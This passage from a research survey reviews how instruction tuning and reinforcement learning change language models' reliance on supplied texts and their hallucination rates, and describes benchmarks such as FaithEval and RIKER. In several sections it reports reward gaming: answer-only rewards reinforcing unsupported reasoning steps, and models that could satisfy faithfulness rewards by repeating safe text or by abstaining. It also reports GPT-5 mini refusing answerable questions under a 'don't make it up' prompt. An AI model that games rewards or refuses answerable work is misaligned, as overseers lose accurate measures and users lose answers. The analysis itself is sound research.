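OpenAI's three kinds of trained model differed in training data, training method and probably answer length, so their hallucination rates cannot show which difference mattered. Other researchers have since varied one part of the training and held the rest fixed. In their experiments, instruction tuning either increased or decreased how much models relied on a supplied text, depending on the training examples and how long training lasted.

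### Reliance on the text rises, then falls

To test whether a model answers from a supplied text or from memory, researchers can give it a text that contradicts what it learned earlier. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) ran this test at intervals during instruction tuning. They trained three base models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) on three public instruction sets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca), for up to two passes through the data.

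One of their tests uses biographies of 500 real people in which a program has swapped names and other details. Another has 400 questions about passages describing invented world events. In a third, the model must give a famous saying the wrong ending, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". The researchers counted how often the output contained the answer the prompt called for and how often it contained the memorized one.

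Llama 2 initially followed the supplied text in 30% of cases. The rate rose to 60% early in training and then fell to around 35%. On the invented world events, with TULU as the training data, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the training data. Scores on standard benchmarks, including SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain the answers, kept rising long after the peak. A developer who tracked only those benchmarks would have missed the decline. Explicitly telling the model to prioritize the text over its memory did not prevent the decline.

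In the Llama 2 example, longer training reversed most of the gain, but the final 35% is still slightly above the starting point. When Goyal and colleagues published the paper at a conference in 2025, they changed "Can Worsen Context Reliance" in the subtitle to "May Not Actually Improve Context Reliance".

### Why known answers strengthen memory

Goyal and colleagues tested possible causes of the decline by changing the training data for Llama 2. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals. Removing them did not stop the decline on altered passages about capitals, so the decline was not simply due to memorizing those facts during tuning. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include a text, but the model's reliance on the text still rose and then fell when the researchers trained on those examples alone or on SQuAD, so a shortage of text-based tasks does not explain the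 decline either.

The filter that worked removed examples the model could answer without reading the text. For example, "Lionel Messi plays for which country?" doesn't require the supplied overview of Messi's career, whereas a request to rank players by their scores requires the supplied table. The researchers hid each text, measured how well the model could still predict the target answer, and discarded the 25% of examples it predicted best. Training on the remaining examples barely reduced reliance on the text with Alpaca and did not reduce it with SQuAD.

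Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall as follows:

1. At first the model does badly on examples that require the text. They produce the largest errors, so they have the most influence on training, and the model learns to attend to the text.
2. As it gets better at these examples, their errors shrink and so does their influence.
3. Most of the remaining error now comes from examples whose answers the model already knows. It can reduce that error further by drawing on memory, so its attention shifts from the text back to the subject of the question.
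4. When a text later contradicts its memory, the model is more likely to give the remembered answer.

They analyse this in a very small model whose input is a text *c*, a subject *s* and a relation *r*, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The model's score for a candidate answer *a* is

z(a) = α_c·v_c(a) + α_s·v_s(a) + α_r·v_r(a),

where each α is the attention paid to that part of the input and each v is how strongly that part points to *a*. Training minimizes −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct answer's score is −(1 − p), so an example loses influence as p approaches 1.

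Suppose 60 training examples require the text and 40 have answers the model already knows, and each example's influence is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If p starts at 0.2 for the 60 and 0.6 for the 40, their total influence is 60 × 0.8 = 48 against 40 × 0.4 = 16, and attention moves towards the text. If p later reaches 0.95 and 0.85, the totals are 3 and 6, and attention moves back, even though most examples still require the text. Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal happens in their small model under certain assumptions. Average attention to the text also rose and then fell in the full-size Llama model, but they do not claim that this caused the change in answers.

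An obvious remedy is to train on altered passages, where answering from memory gives the wrong answer. Goyal and colleagues added a set of these passages equal to 10% of Alpaca's size. The model then followed altered biographies more often, but it did no better on the sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD's ordinary passages fell from 76% to 62%. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) applies the same remedy to retrieval-augmented generation.

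### The same examples with and without a text

Filtering changes both the tasks a model is trained on and how much those tasks depend on a text. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, kept the tasks the same by training on the same 29,000 instructions and answers twice, once with relevant passages and once without. They then tested the models on 11 sets of questions with accompanying texts, including one whose texts conflict with common knowledge.

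| Base model | All 11 sets, trained without passages | All 11 sets, trained with passages | Conflict set, trained without passages | Conflict set, trained with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Training with passages raised the average score by 5.5 points, but Llama 2 lost 9.6 points on one set. In a test of Llama 3.1, the version trained with passages attended most to the supplied text for 61% of the tokens it wrote, compared with 24% for the other version. Training with passages also lowered the score on questions without a text. Among single models trained on a mixture of examples with and without passages, the most balanced had passages in about half its examples.

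Including passages in the training data did not always help. When Llama 3.1 was also trained to predict the words of the passages, its average fell to 55.9, below the 57.7 it scored when trained without passages. Lee and colleagues suggest that this encourages the model to memorize the passages instead of learning to use them.

These results are compatible with the rise and fall that Goyal and colleagues observed. Lee and colleagues compared finished models, so reliance on the text could have peaked and declined during training and still ended higher in the models trained with passages. They also report a similar trend in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. This extends the finding to larger models but is a weaker test of what full instruction tuning does to them.

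### Chat markers and lost context-awareness

A model can become worse at using a supplied text after instruction tuning without having lost the ability to read it. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. Most made more errors after instruction tuning when the prompt included the usual chat markers, which separate the user's words from the assistant's.

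Removing the markers greatly reduced the errors. For example, the chat version of Llama 2 13B recovered 92.1% of the key words with markers and 95.8% without. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the markers must have been suppressing an ability it still had. The markers also reduced its attention to the user's words. Artificially restoring some of that attention raised the share of key words recovered to 93.8%, but slightly lowered the model's score on DROP.

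Wang and colleagues think models learn this bias from training examples that they can answer without the user's text. To find the examples that depend on the text, they measured a small tuned model's attention to it while the model produced each answer. At their chosen threshold, only 10% of the examples in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM depended on the text.

They then added a special marker to those instructions during supervised fine-tuning and to every test prompt. Across nine combinations of base model and training set, this raised SQuAD scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Retrieval of hidden sentences improved most for Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT, from 34% to 70%. General chat quality improved in six combinations and fell in three.

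The marker reduced the problem compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but these comparisons do not show that it restored the base models' performance. The SQuAD measure also counts any response that contains the reference answer as correct, even if the response adds unsupported claims. It therefore provides evidence about how well models find information in a text but does not measure how often they hallucinate.

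### The trade-off between following instructions and faithfulness

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained models on text-based tasks and general instructions, varying which came first. In one experiment, they trained LLaMA-7B, a base model, to answer questions and summarize articles from supplied texts, then trained it on general instructions, excluding examples that came with a text. After the second stage, GPT-4's score for how well the model followed instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. The model's faithfulness score on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, a relative drop of 33%. A program computes the faithfulness score by estimating whether the source text entails each sentence.

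For the reverse order, they took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already tuned on conversations, and trained it on the text-based tasks. Its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49. They also tried mixing the two kinds of data:

| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness: summaries and full-sentence answers | Faithfulness: extracted answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
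| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Text-based tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixture of both | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixture, then its own best-rated answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The mixture kept nearly all of the gain in faithfulness and lost only 0.04 in instruction following. The severe trade-off therefore seems to come mainly from training on one kind of task after the other, not from an inherent conflict between the two abilities. In the last row, automatic judges selected the model's best answers for another round of training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have overfitted to the judges' measures, which were of the same kinds as those in the final test.

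The rise from 0.10 to 0.92 on extracted answers is partly due to format. An extracted answer counts as faithful only if it appears word for word in the passages, so a correct answer in a full sentence can score zero. Wu and colleagues note that Vicuna did not follow their answer template before the extra training.

They also found that answer length explains some, but not all, of the trade-off. After LLaMA-7B was trained on general instructions, its faithfulness fell substantially even for answers no longer than the reference, and fell further for answers over 100 tokens longer than the reference. In the reverse experiment, instruction-following scores fell by 37% in a sample of all answers and by 22% among answers whose length was similar before and after training.

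### Fine-tuning can add false facts

Length has a similar effect when there is no source text. Lin, Gao and colleagues, in *FLAME* (2024), had models write biographies from memory, then used an automatic scorer to split them into single facts and check each one. This measures factual correctness, not faithfulness. Their preference training used DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without the reinforcement learning step in RLHF. The results for Llama 2 70B were:

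| Stage | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After preference training as well | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |

Both steps added more false facts than correct ones. Preference training also made the biographies about 22% longer. On a separate set of factual instructions, it raised the share of correct facts from 38.6% to 41.6%, but it also raised the number of false facts per answer from 29.0 to 34.6.

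Lin and colleagues found another cause in a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned one copy on biographies that the base model had written without outside sources and another on more accurate biographies that it had written using a search system. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies was less accurate (35.7% against 37.9%). The researchers think that training a model on facts it hasn't already learned encourages it to make things up.

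This cause may not apply to closed-domain answering, where the model can take unfamiliar facts from the supplied text. A preference for longer answers could still raise the hallucination rate per answer.

### Reinforcement learning for faithfulness

Rewarding correct answers does not reliably make a model more faithful. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They trained three models on 8,000 questions and tested them on five question sets with supplied texts. A language model judged whether each final answer was faithful. The table gives the percentage of faithful answers, followed by the F1 score for accuracy:

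| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for correct answers only | Reward for faithful steps too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 69.7 / 47.3 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 82.3 / 61.3 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 91.1 / 69.0 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

When training rewarded only correct answers, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that were unfaithful rose from 9.9% to 18.2%, although its accuracy improved slightly. The DeepSeek model's final answers became more faithful, but its reasoning became less faithful. A model can reach a correct answer through an unsupported step, and rewarding only the answer then reinforces that step.

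Nie and colleagues' own method, FaithRL, checks every sentence of the reasoning against the text. When it finds an unsupported sentence, it cuts the reasoning just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. If the final answer is correct, FaithRL rewards supported sentences and penalizes unsupported ones. If the answer is wrong, it penalizes the whole response. Models could exploit this scheme by repeating safe statements from the text, so the researchers also penalized repetition.

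FaithRL helped the weakest model most. For Qwen3-1.7B, it beat supervised fine-tuning by almost 5 points on accuracy but by only 0.4 points on faithfulness, which is less than the typical variation between runs. Nie and colleagues did not fully test it on larger models. *GRACE* (2026) supports the warning about answer-only rewards. In its experiments, such a reward lowered the faithfulness of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both accuracy and faithfulness.

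The benefit may also carry over to other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model with an added reward for answers that the text supports, using data unrelated to the final test. The model followed altered passages more faithfully than one rewarded only for accuracy, but its average accuracy was slightly lower.

A model could also satisfy a faithfulness reward by declining to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by pairing each question with one text that contains enough information and one that does not:

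| Text | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A model that always abstains earns 0 per pair, and one that always answers earns at most 0, even if it is correct whenever the text is sufficient. A model that answers correctly from the sufficient text and abstains on the insufficient one earns 2, so the reward favours models that can tell the two kinds of text apart. However, a model that misreads a sufficient text and answers wrongly still scores better than one that abstains on it.

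### Separating the causes of a lower hallucination rate

A hallucination rate can fall by half even if a model follows the text no more closely. Suppose it attempts a share A of questions, each answer contains k claims, and each claim independently has a probability h of being unsupported. The rate per question asked is then

A × (1 − (1 − h)^k).

If a model answers every question with six claims, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported by the text, 26.5% of questions get an answer with at least one unsupported claim. If instruction tuning halves the number of claims to three and leads the model to decline 10% of the questions, that share falls to 12.8%, even though each claim is still as likely to be unsupported. Reporting the rate per claim removes most of the effect of length, and researchers can also compare answers of similar length, as Wu and colleagues did.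 To measure abstention separately, a test needs some texts that contain enough information to answer the question and some that don't, with a separate answer rate for each group.

Learning the task format can reduce h itself, because a model that recognizes a question no longer does what GPT-3 did, which was to continue the article and invent details. Giving the base model worked examples partly controls for this effect. Wang and colleagues' comparison with and without chat markers is a cleaner control, because the weights are the same in both conditions.

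Texts that contradict what a model remembers give the most direct evidence of greater reliance on the text, because the correct response differs from the remembered one. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that training with passages can increase this reliance, but not that instruction tuning in general does. Goyal and colleagues' results show that an increase early in training can largely disappear later.

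OpenAI's published rates do not separate these causes, so the fall from 41% to 21% could combine all four effects, in unknown proportions.

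## Tests with missing, altered or invented facts

Researchers who control the supplied text can set the right response to each question in advance. They then don't have to judge what is true in the world, and a short program can often score the responses. To do this, they leave the answer out of the text, alter the text so that it contradicts what models have learned, or invent the people and events.

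### One item of each design

The first two items below come from *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), a set of 4,900 questions with supplied texts. The third is typical of RIKER, a test that Roig built on invented business documents (*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, 2025).

| Design | Supplied text | Question | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
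| Missing answer | Gives the share of Dallas commuters who drove alone in 2009, but the shares for carpooling and transit only for 2015 | Which group was larger in 2009, carpooling or transit? | Unknown |
| Altered fact | Claims that wood is magnetic | Which statement best explains why a tree branch floats on water? | Wood is magnetic |
| Invented facts | A lease between people who do not exist | What is the monthly rent? | The rent stated in the lease |

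The missing-answer design became standard in 2018 with SQuAD 2.0, for which crowd workers wrote questions that look answerable from a paragraph but are not. Ming and colleagues instead used a language model to remove the evidence from existing passages, and people then checked the results. This allows the same question to be tested with and without the evidence. They tested 18 chat models released up to September 2024 and told them to reply "unknown" if the context lacked the information. Every model did worse on the edited passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly with the original passages but correctly declined to answer only 7.4% with the edited ones.

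Ming and colleagues made the altered-fact items by taking about 1,000 school science questions and having a language model write a passage supporting a wrong answer to each. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly from memory. When given the false passages, it chose the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time.

Faulty items may have caused some of these failures. A program accepted a passage if it contained all the words of the intended answer, which does not guarantee that the passage supports that answer. For example, a passage could say that wood is magnetic without explaining how magnetism makes a branch float. But people scored 95% on a sample of the items, so faulty passages can explain only a small part of GPT-4o's result.

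Using invented facts almost entirely prevents a model from answering from memory. If a program has just made up a lease, for example, the rent in it appears in no training data, so a model can get it right only by reading the text.

### RIKER's simulated documents

Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, generates the answers first and the documents second:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, properties and contracts, and the relationships between them.
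2. It turns the database into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, using templates. The documents fit together, so an agent who closed a lease can also appear in a field report and an evaluation. No language model helps to write them.
3. It generates questions and takes the answers from the database.

The model receives all the documents in its prompt. About half the questions are about a fact in one document, and about 40% require combining several documents, for example to count a landlord's leases. The remaining 10% are probes, which have no answer. Some are about people who don't appear in the documents, and others are about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

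RIKER has three measures. *Grounding* (G) is the percentage of single-document questions that a model answers correctly. *Fabrication* (F) is the percentage of probes that it gets wrong, normally by giving a specific answer instead of declining. *Faithfulness* is the percentage of correct responses across both kinds of question. This is broader than the usual meaning of faithfulness, because a model also loses points for failing to find a fact.

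Single-document questions outnumber probes by five to one, so faithfulness works out as

(5G + (100 − F)) / 6.

With the shortest set of documents, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B had a grounding score of 91.4% and a fabrication rate of 40.9%. Its combined score, faithfulness, was still 86.0%, so a model can score well on faithfulness despite a strong tendency to invent answers.

Roig tested 33 models on 110 documents totaling about 32,000 tokens (32K). Fewer models could accept the longer document sets, so Roig tested 24 at 128K and 11 at 200K. A larger follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), covered 35 models and used more questions. It also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The table gives fabrication rates in percent from the first study and then the follow-up. The follow-up figures are each model's lowest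 rate at any temperature.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 / 1.2 | 7.9 / 3.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9 / 7.0 | 9.6 / 8.0 | 15.2 / 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.5 / 6.4 | 20.4 / 7.4 | Not tested |
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2 / 7.0 | 22.9 / 13.8 | 78.6 / 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.8 / 49.5 | 53.3 / 56.7 | Not tested |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 93.2 / 78.3 | 96.3 / 85.8 | Not tested |

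GLM-4.5's fabrication rate of zero at 32K is based on only 11 probes, a tenth of the 110 questions, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Asking each probe eight times does not produce 88 independent questions. A model that fabricates on a fraction p of all possible probes has a (1 − p)¹¹ chance of fabricating on none of the 11, which is still 5% when p is 24%. In an additional experiment with 600 probes, GLM-4.5 fabricated 2.1% of the time, so its rate seems to be very low, though not zero.

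Small samples do not explain all the differences between the two studies. Qwen3-Next-80B fabricated on 19.9% of the 600 probes, more than twice its rate in the follow-up at either 32K or 128K. The studies used different documents, questions and temperatures. Results can also vary with the servers used. In the follow-up, DeepSeek-V3.1's fabrication rate was 14.4% on one set of servers and 6.4% on another. Roig suspects that different versions of the software running the model caused the gap.

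Models usually fabricated more when given longer texts. In the follow-up, fabrication rates were below 10% for 7 of 35 models at 32K tokens, 5 of 26 at 128K and none of 11 at 200K. The 200K result is partly due to which models could be tested, since the five with the lowest rates at 32K could not accept texts that long. GLM-4.6 provides clearer evidence of the effect of length because it was tested at all three lengths and its rate rose about tenfold.

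The follow-up also shows that finding facts and not inventing them are separate abilities. GLM-4.5-Air and Llama-3.1-70B both answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly at 32K, so a test with only answerable questions would score them about the same. But GLM-4.5-Air fabricated answers on 3.4% of the probes, and Llama-3.1-70B did so on 49.5%.

The median model in the follow-up fabricated on about 25% of the probes at 32K. Every probe is unanswerable, so such fabrications would be rarer in an ordinary mix of questions. Roig tested only open-weight models available by the end of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer or proprietary systems.

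### When refusal passes for faithfulness

A model that refuses every question never fabricates, and a very weak model can also have a fairly low fabrication rate while being useless. In Roig's first study at 128K, Llama-3.2-1B fabricated on 32.9% of probes and Mistral-Large-3 on 40.0%. But Llama-3.2-1B answered only 7.8% of single-document questions correctly, compared with 89.4% for Mistral-Large-3.

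Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured how an instruction against making things up affects answers to both kinds of question. They inserted invented facts about the characters into text from Honoré de Balzac's novels, then asked models 30 questions. Some answers were stated in the text, some had to be inferred from it, and some were absent. The standard prompt told models to give the most logical answer based on the text if none was stated outright. The second prompt also told them to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was absent, and ended with "Don't make it up."

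The table gives the percentage of correct responses with the standard prompt and then with the added instruction, averaged over different text lengths and positions of the facts.

| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Absent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
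| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

The instruction made little difference to Gemini and Claude. DeepSeek became better at recognizing absent facts, with almost no loss of accuracy on other questions. GPT-5 mini improved the most on absent facts, but it also began to refuse questions that could be answered from the text. This loss was greatest when the text filled the model's entire context window of 272,000 tokens. At that length, its score fell from 89% to 72% on stated facts and from 88% to 68% on inferences, while its score on absent facts rose from 73% to 90%.

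Whether such an instruction is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Let u be the share of questions with no answer in the text, g the gain on those questions and c the loss on the rest. The instruction increases the total number of correct responses if

u·g > (1 − u)·c.

For GPT-5 mini, g averages 15.7 points and c is 4.9 (the mean of its two losses), so the instruction helps if more than about 24% of questions are unanswerable. With a full context window, the threshold is about 52%. Both thresholds assume that a wrong answer and a needless refusal are equally bad. A lawyer checking a contract might accept several needless refusals to avoid one invented clause, which would lower the threshold.

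In the most extreme case, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered the facts around the middle of a full-length text. With the added instruction, GPT-5 mini got none of the questions about stated facts or inferences right and scored 100% on absent facts. Each score comes from only ten questions, but the results show that a model can get a perfect faithfulness score without getting any answerable question right. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili therefore recommend reading the faithfulness score alongside the share of answerable questions that the model gets right.

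*FaithEval* reports a milder example of the same side effect. Some of its items pair two disagreeing passages, such as one that calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker and another that calls it William Shakespeare, and the model should reply "conflict". When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to questions with ordinary passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

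Part of the benefit of such instructions may come from giving the model an acceptable way to decline. *PhantomFill* (2026) isolates this effect by asking models to fill in forms with fields that have no correct value. One version of the form lets the model decline, and another requires an answer. The test also counts responses that break the form's format, because the software that receives such a refusal handles it as a malfunction.

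### Measuring the effect of "use only the text"

Developers often tell models to answer only from the supplied material. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tried to measure how this instruction affects six models on 125 questions. The models received short facts from the public database Wikidata, such as a university's name and country, rather than passages. A "strict" prompt told them to use only the provided facts, while a "permissive" one let them add their own knowledge.

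With no facts supplied, the models' average F1 score was 0.299 when they could answer from memory and 0.035 under the strict prompt, which barred this. They mostly obeyed, even though it meant withholding answers they knew. Abstaining is the right response in closed-domain answering, but it earns no credit under F1.

This effect had distorted an earlier analysis by Canedo, which compared models that had facts and the strict prompt with models that had neither. Supplying facts appeared to make answers worse on questions that needed three or four steps of reasoning. When both groups had the strict prompt, facts helped on three-step questions, and the result for four-step questions was inconclusive. Canedo retracted the original finding.

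Canedo could not answer the more practical question of whether the strict prompt lowers accuracy when the supplied facts are correct, because the prompts also produced different answer formats. The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", followed by the supporting facts, while the permissive prompt set no format and usually produced ordinary prose. The scoring program looked for the "Answer:" line and, if it found none, used a backup method to extract an answer from the prose.

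The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one with the backup method on, and 0.039 higher with it off. Both differences were statistically significant and came from the same stored responses. The backup method recovered 76 responses, all from the permissive prompt, which raised that prompt's average by 0.085 and left the strict prompt's unchanged. The size and direction of the difference depended on how the program read the answers, so adding more questions would not have solved the problem.

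A sound comparison would use the same answer format for both prompts and check that the scorer reads both sets of responses equally well. It would also vary the restriction separately from the demand for supporting facts, which might itself affect accuracy. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's experiment largely avoids the formatting problem because both prompts require a numbered list of answers.

### Artificial texts and short answers

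RIKER's documents are tidier than most real ones. They contain no scanning errors or contradictions, and each type follows a limited set of templates. Roig regards success on them as necessary but not sufficient, because a system that cannot extract known facts from clean documents is unlikely to do so from messy ones. Balzac's novels provide more natural prose, but they have little in common with a contract or a medical record.

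A more serious limit for measuring hallucination is that these tests usually ask for a name, a number or a single choice. They detect an invented answer to an unanswerable question, but they often miss an unsupported detail added to a sound answer, such as the Prince of Wales in the Forth Bridge example. *FaithEval* marks a response correct if it mentions the expected answer, whatever else it contains. RIKER requires replies in a set format, which leaves little room for additions. A fabrication rate from RIKER is therefore not comparable with InstructGPT's 21%, which comes from raters reading whole answers to ordinary requests.

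### Should a model follow a text it has reason to think false?

Altered-fact tests also assume that a model should follow the supplied text even when it is false, which is disputed. Ming and colleagues count "wood is buoyant" as a failure, although it correctly explains why a branch floats. Their prompt did tell the model to use only the context. Following the text also makes practical sense, since a company's current price list should override prices the model learned in training, and a model often cannot determine whether the text is wrong or its training data is out of date.

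The case against always following the supplied text is strongest for systems that search the web, because the retrieved pages may contain mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. A faithful summary of a false article would misinform someone who wants to know why branches float. Canedo describes research that aims for a middle position, in which a model relies on a text when there is good reason to. One group of researchers calls this "situated faithfulness".

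Much of the disagreement is about whether the user is asking what the document says or what is true. *FaithEval* mixes the two, since its instructions restrict the model to the passage while its questions are about the world. A good reply to a real user might report the passage's claim and warn that it is false, but a multiple-choice test doesn't offer that option. A low score on altered facts can therefore mean that the model ignored the text, or that it read the text and rejected it. Invented facts avoid this ambiguity because the model has learned nothing that contradicts them.

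## Automatic judges and how far they agree with people

When the right response is a name or a number, a short program can score it. Scoring a free-form answer means comparing everything in it with the source text, which is slow for people, so many researchers use an automatic judge. The judge may be a word-counting formula, a small model trained to detect hallucinations, or a general-purpose language model with instructions. Its mistakes affect the published hallucination rate. To measure these mistakes, researchers have people label some of the same answers, then calculate the judge's sensitivity (the share of hallucinated answers it flags) and specificity (the share of sound answers it passes).

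### From word counts to language models

One reply to the question about the opening of the Forth Bridge was "It opened in March 1890, and the Prince of Wales performed the ceremony." The claim about the Prince of Wales is true but isn't in the passage, so a judge of faithfulness should flag the reply.

The oldest methods compare words. Exact match gives credit only if the reply is identical to a reference answer, here "March 1890". F1, the measure used on SQuAD, gives partial credit for shared words, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. None of these uses the passage. A fourth measure, K-precision, is the share of the reply's words that appear in the passage. Counting every word, the scores are:

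| Reply | Exact match | F1 | Recall | K-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1890 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| It opened in March 1890. | 0 | 0.57 | 100% | 100% |
| It opened in March 1909. | 0 | 0.29 | 50% | 80% |
| It opened in March 1890, and the Prince of Wales performed the ceremony. | 0 | 0.27 | 100% | 62% |

The reply about the ceremony has about the same F1 as the reply with the wrong year. K-precision penalizes the unsupported addition but still gives the reply with the wrong year a fairly high score, because four of its five words are in the passage. K-precision also ignores word order, so "Edinburgh opened in March 1890" would score 100%.

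An entailment model is a classifier that estimates the probability that one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. When the passage is the premise and the reply is the hypothesis, the probability should be high for "It opened in March 1890" and low for the reply about the ceremony. The researcher chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, and counts any reply that scores below it as hallucinated.

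Trained detectors also compare an answer with a source, but they learn from examples of hallucinated text. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the company Vectara, is widely used. Its open version has only 110 million parameters and learned partly from human labels. MiniCheck learned from faulty examples that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose.

A judge can also check an answer claim by claim, which shows where the problem is. A language model can split the answer into claims, but it may introduce errors, such as writing a claim that contains "it" without saying what "it" refers to.

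Finally, a researcher can give a general-purpose language model the passage, the question, the reply and a definition of hallucination, and ask it for a label. A capable model's training data probably included who opened the bridge, so the model may judge the addition true unless the instructions restrict it to the passage.

### Word overlap and long answers

Exact match and F1 became poor measures once models began to answer in full sentences, as *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) showed with 1,800 annotated responses from Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Annotators checked 1,200 of the responses for correctness, accepting 961 and rejecting 239.

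Of the responses that people accepted, only 22% passed exact match and only 39% had an F1 of at least 0.5. The paper also gives 39% as the share that F1 wrongly rejected, but this conflicts with the median F1 of 0.33, which puts more than half of the correct responses below 0.5. Reference answers averaged only about two words in two of the three question sets, and F1 was most often low because the response was more elaborate than the reference.

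GPT-4 was a much better judge of correctness, accepting 89% of the correct responses and 13% of the incorrect ones. Recall came close, averaging 0.85 on correct responses and 0.23 on incorrect ones, but it cannot detect unsupported additions. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that One Direction is from London, but also connected the band to the Irish town of Mullingar, which the supplied text did not do. Among the word-overlap measures, K-precision agreed best with people on faithfulness, and GPT-4 agreed better still.

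### Human labels for natural hallucinations

To test judges of faithfulness, researchers need answers in which people have marked the hallucinations. RAGTruth (Niu et al., 2024) is one of the largest such collections. It has 17,790 answers from six models (*LUMINA*, 2025) and covers summarization, question answering and writing text from structured data. Annotators marked each hallucinated span and classified it as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. In the Forth Bridge example, the wrong year is a conflict and the ceremony is baseless information.

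The question-answering part contains 5,767 answers to 989 questions, with passages from web searches. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts an answer as hallucinated if it has at least one marked span. By that rule, the hallucination rate ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model.

FaithBench (Bao et al., 2025) contains 750 summaries, one by each of ten models for each of 75 articles. Annotators labelled a hallucination "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or lacked support, "benign" if the article didn't include it but general knowledge supported it, and "questionable" if the case was unclear.

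*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of annotators chose. This produced 396 unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent summaries. The hallucination rate is 53% if only unwanted hallucinations count and 73% if questionable and benign ones count too. Both rates are unusually high because Bao and colleagues chose articles on which automatic detectors disagreed.

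Tamber and colleagues compared detectors on FaithBench, RAGTruth's summaries and two other sets of summaries. They left out FaithBench's benign and questionable cases. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure. The first number in each cell below is for judging the whole summary at once, and the second is for judging it claim by claim.

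| Judge | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
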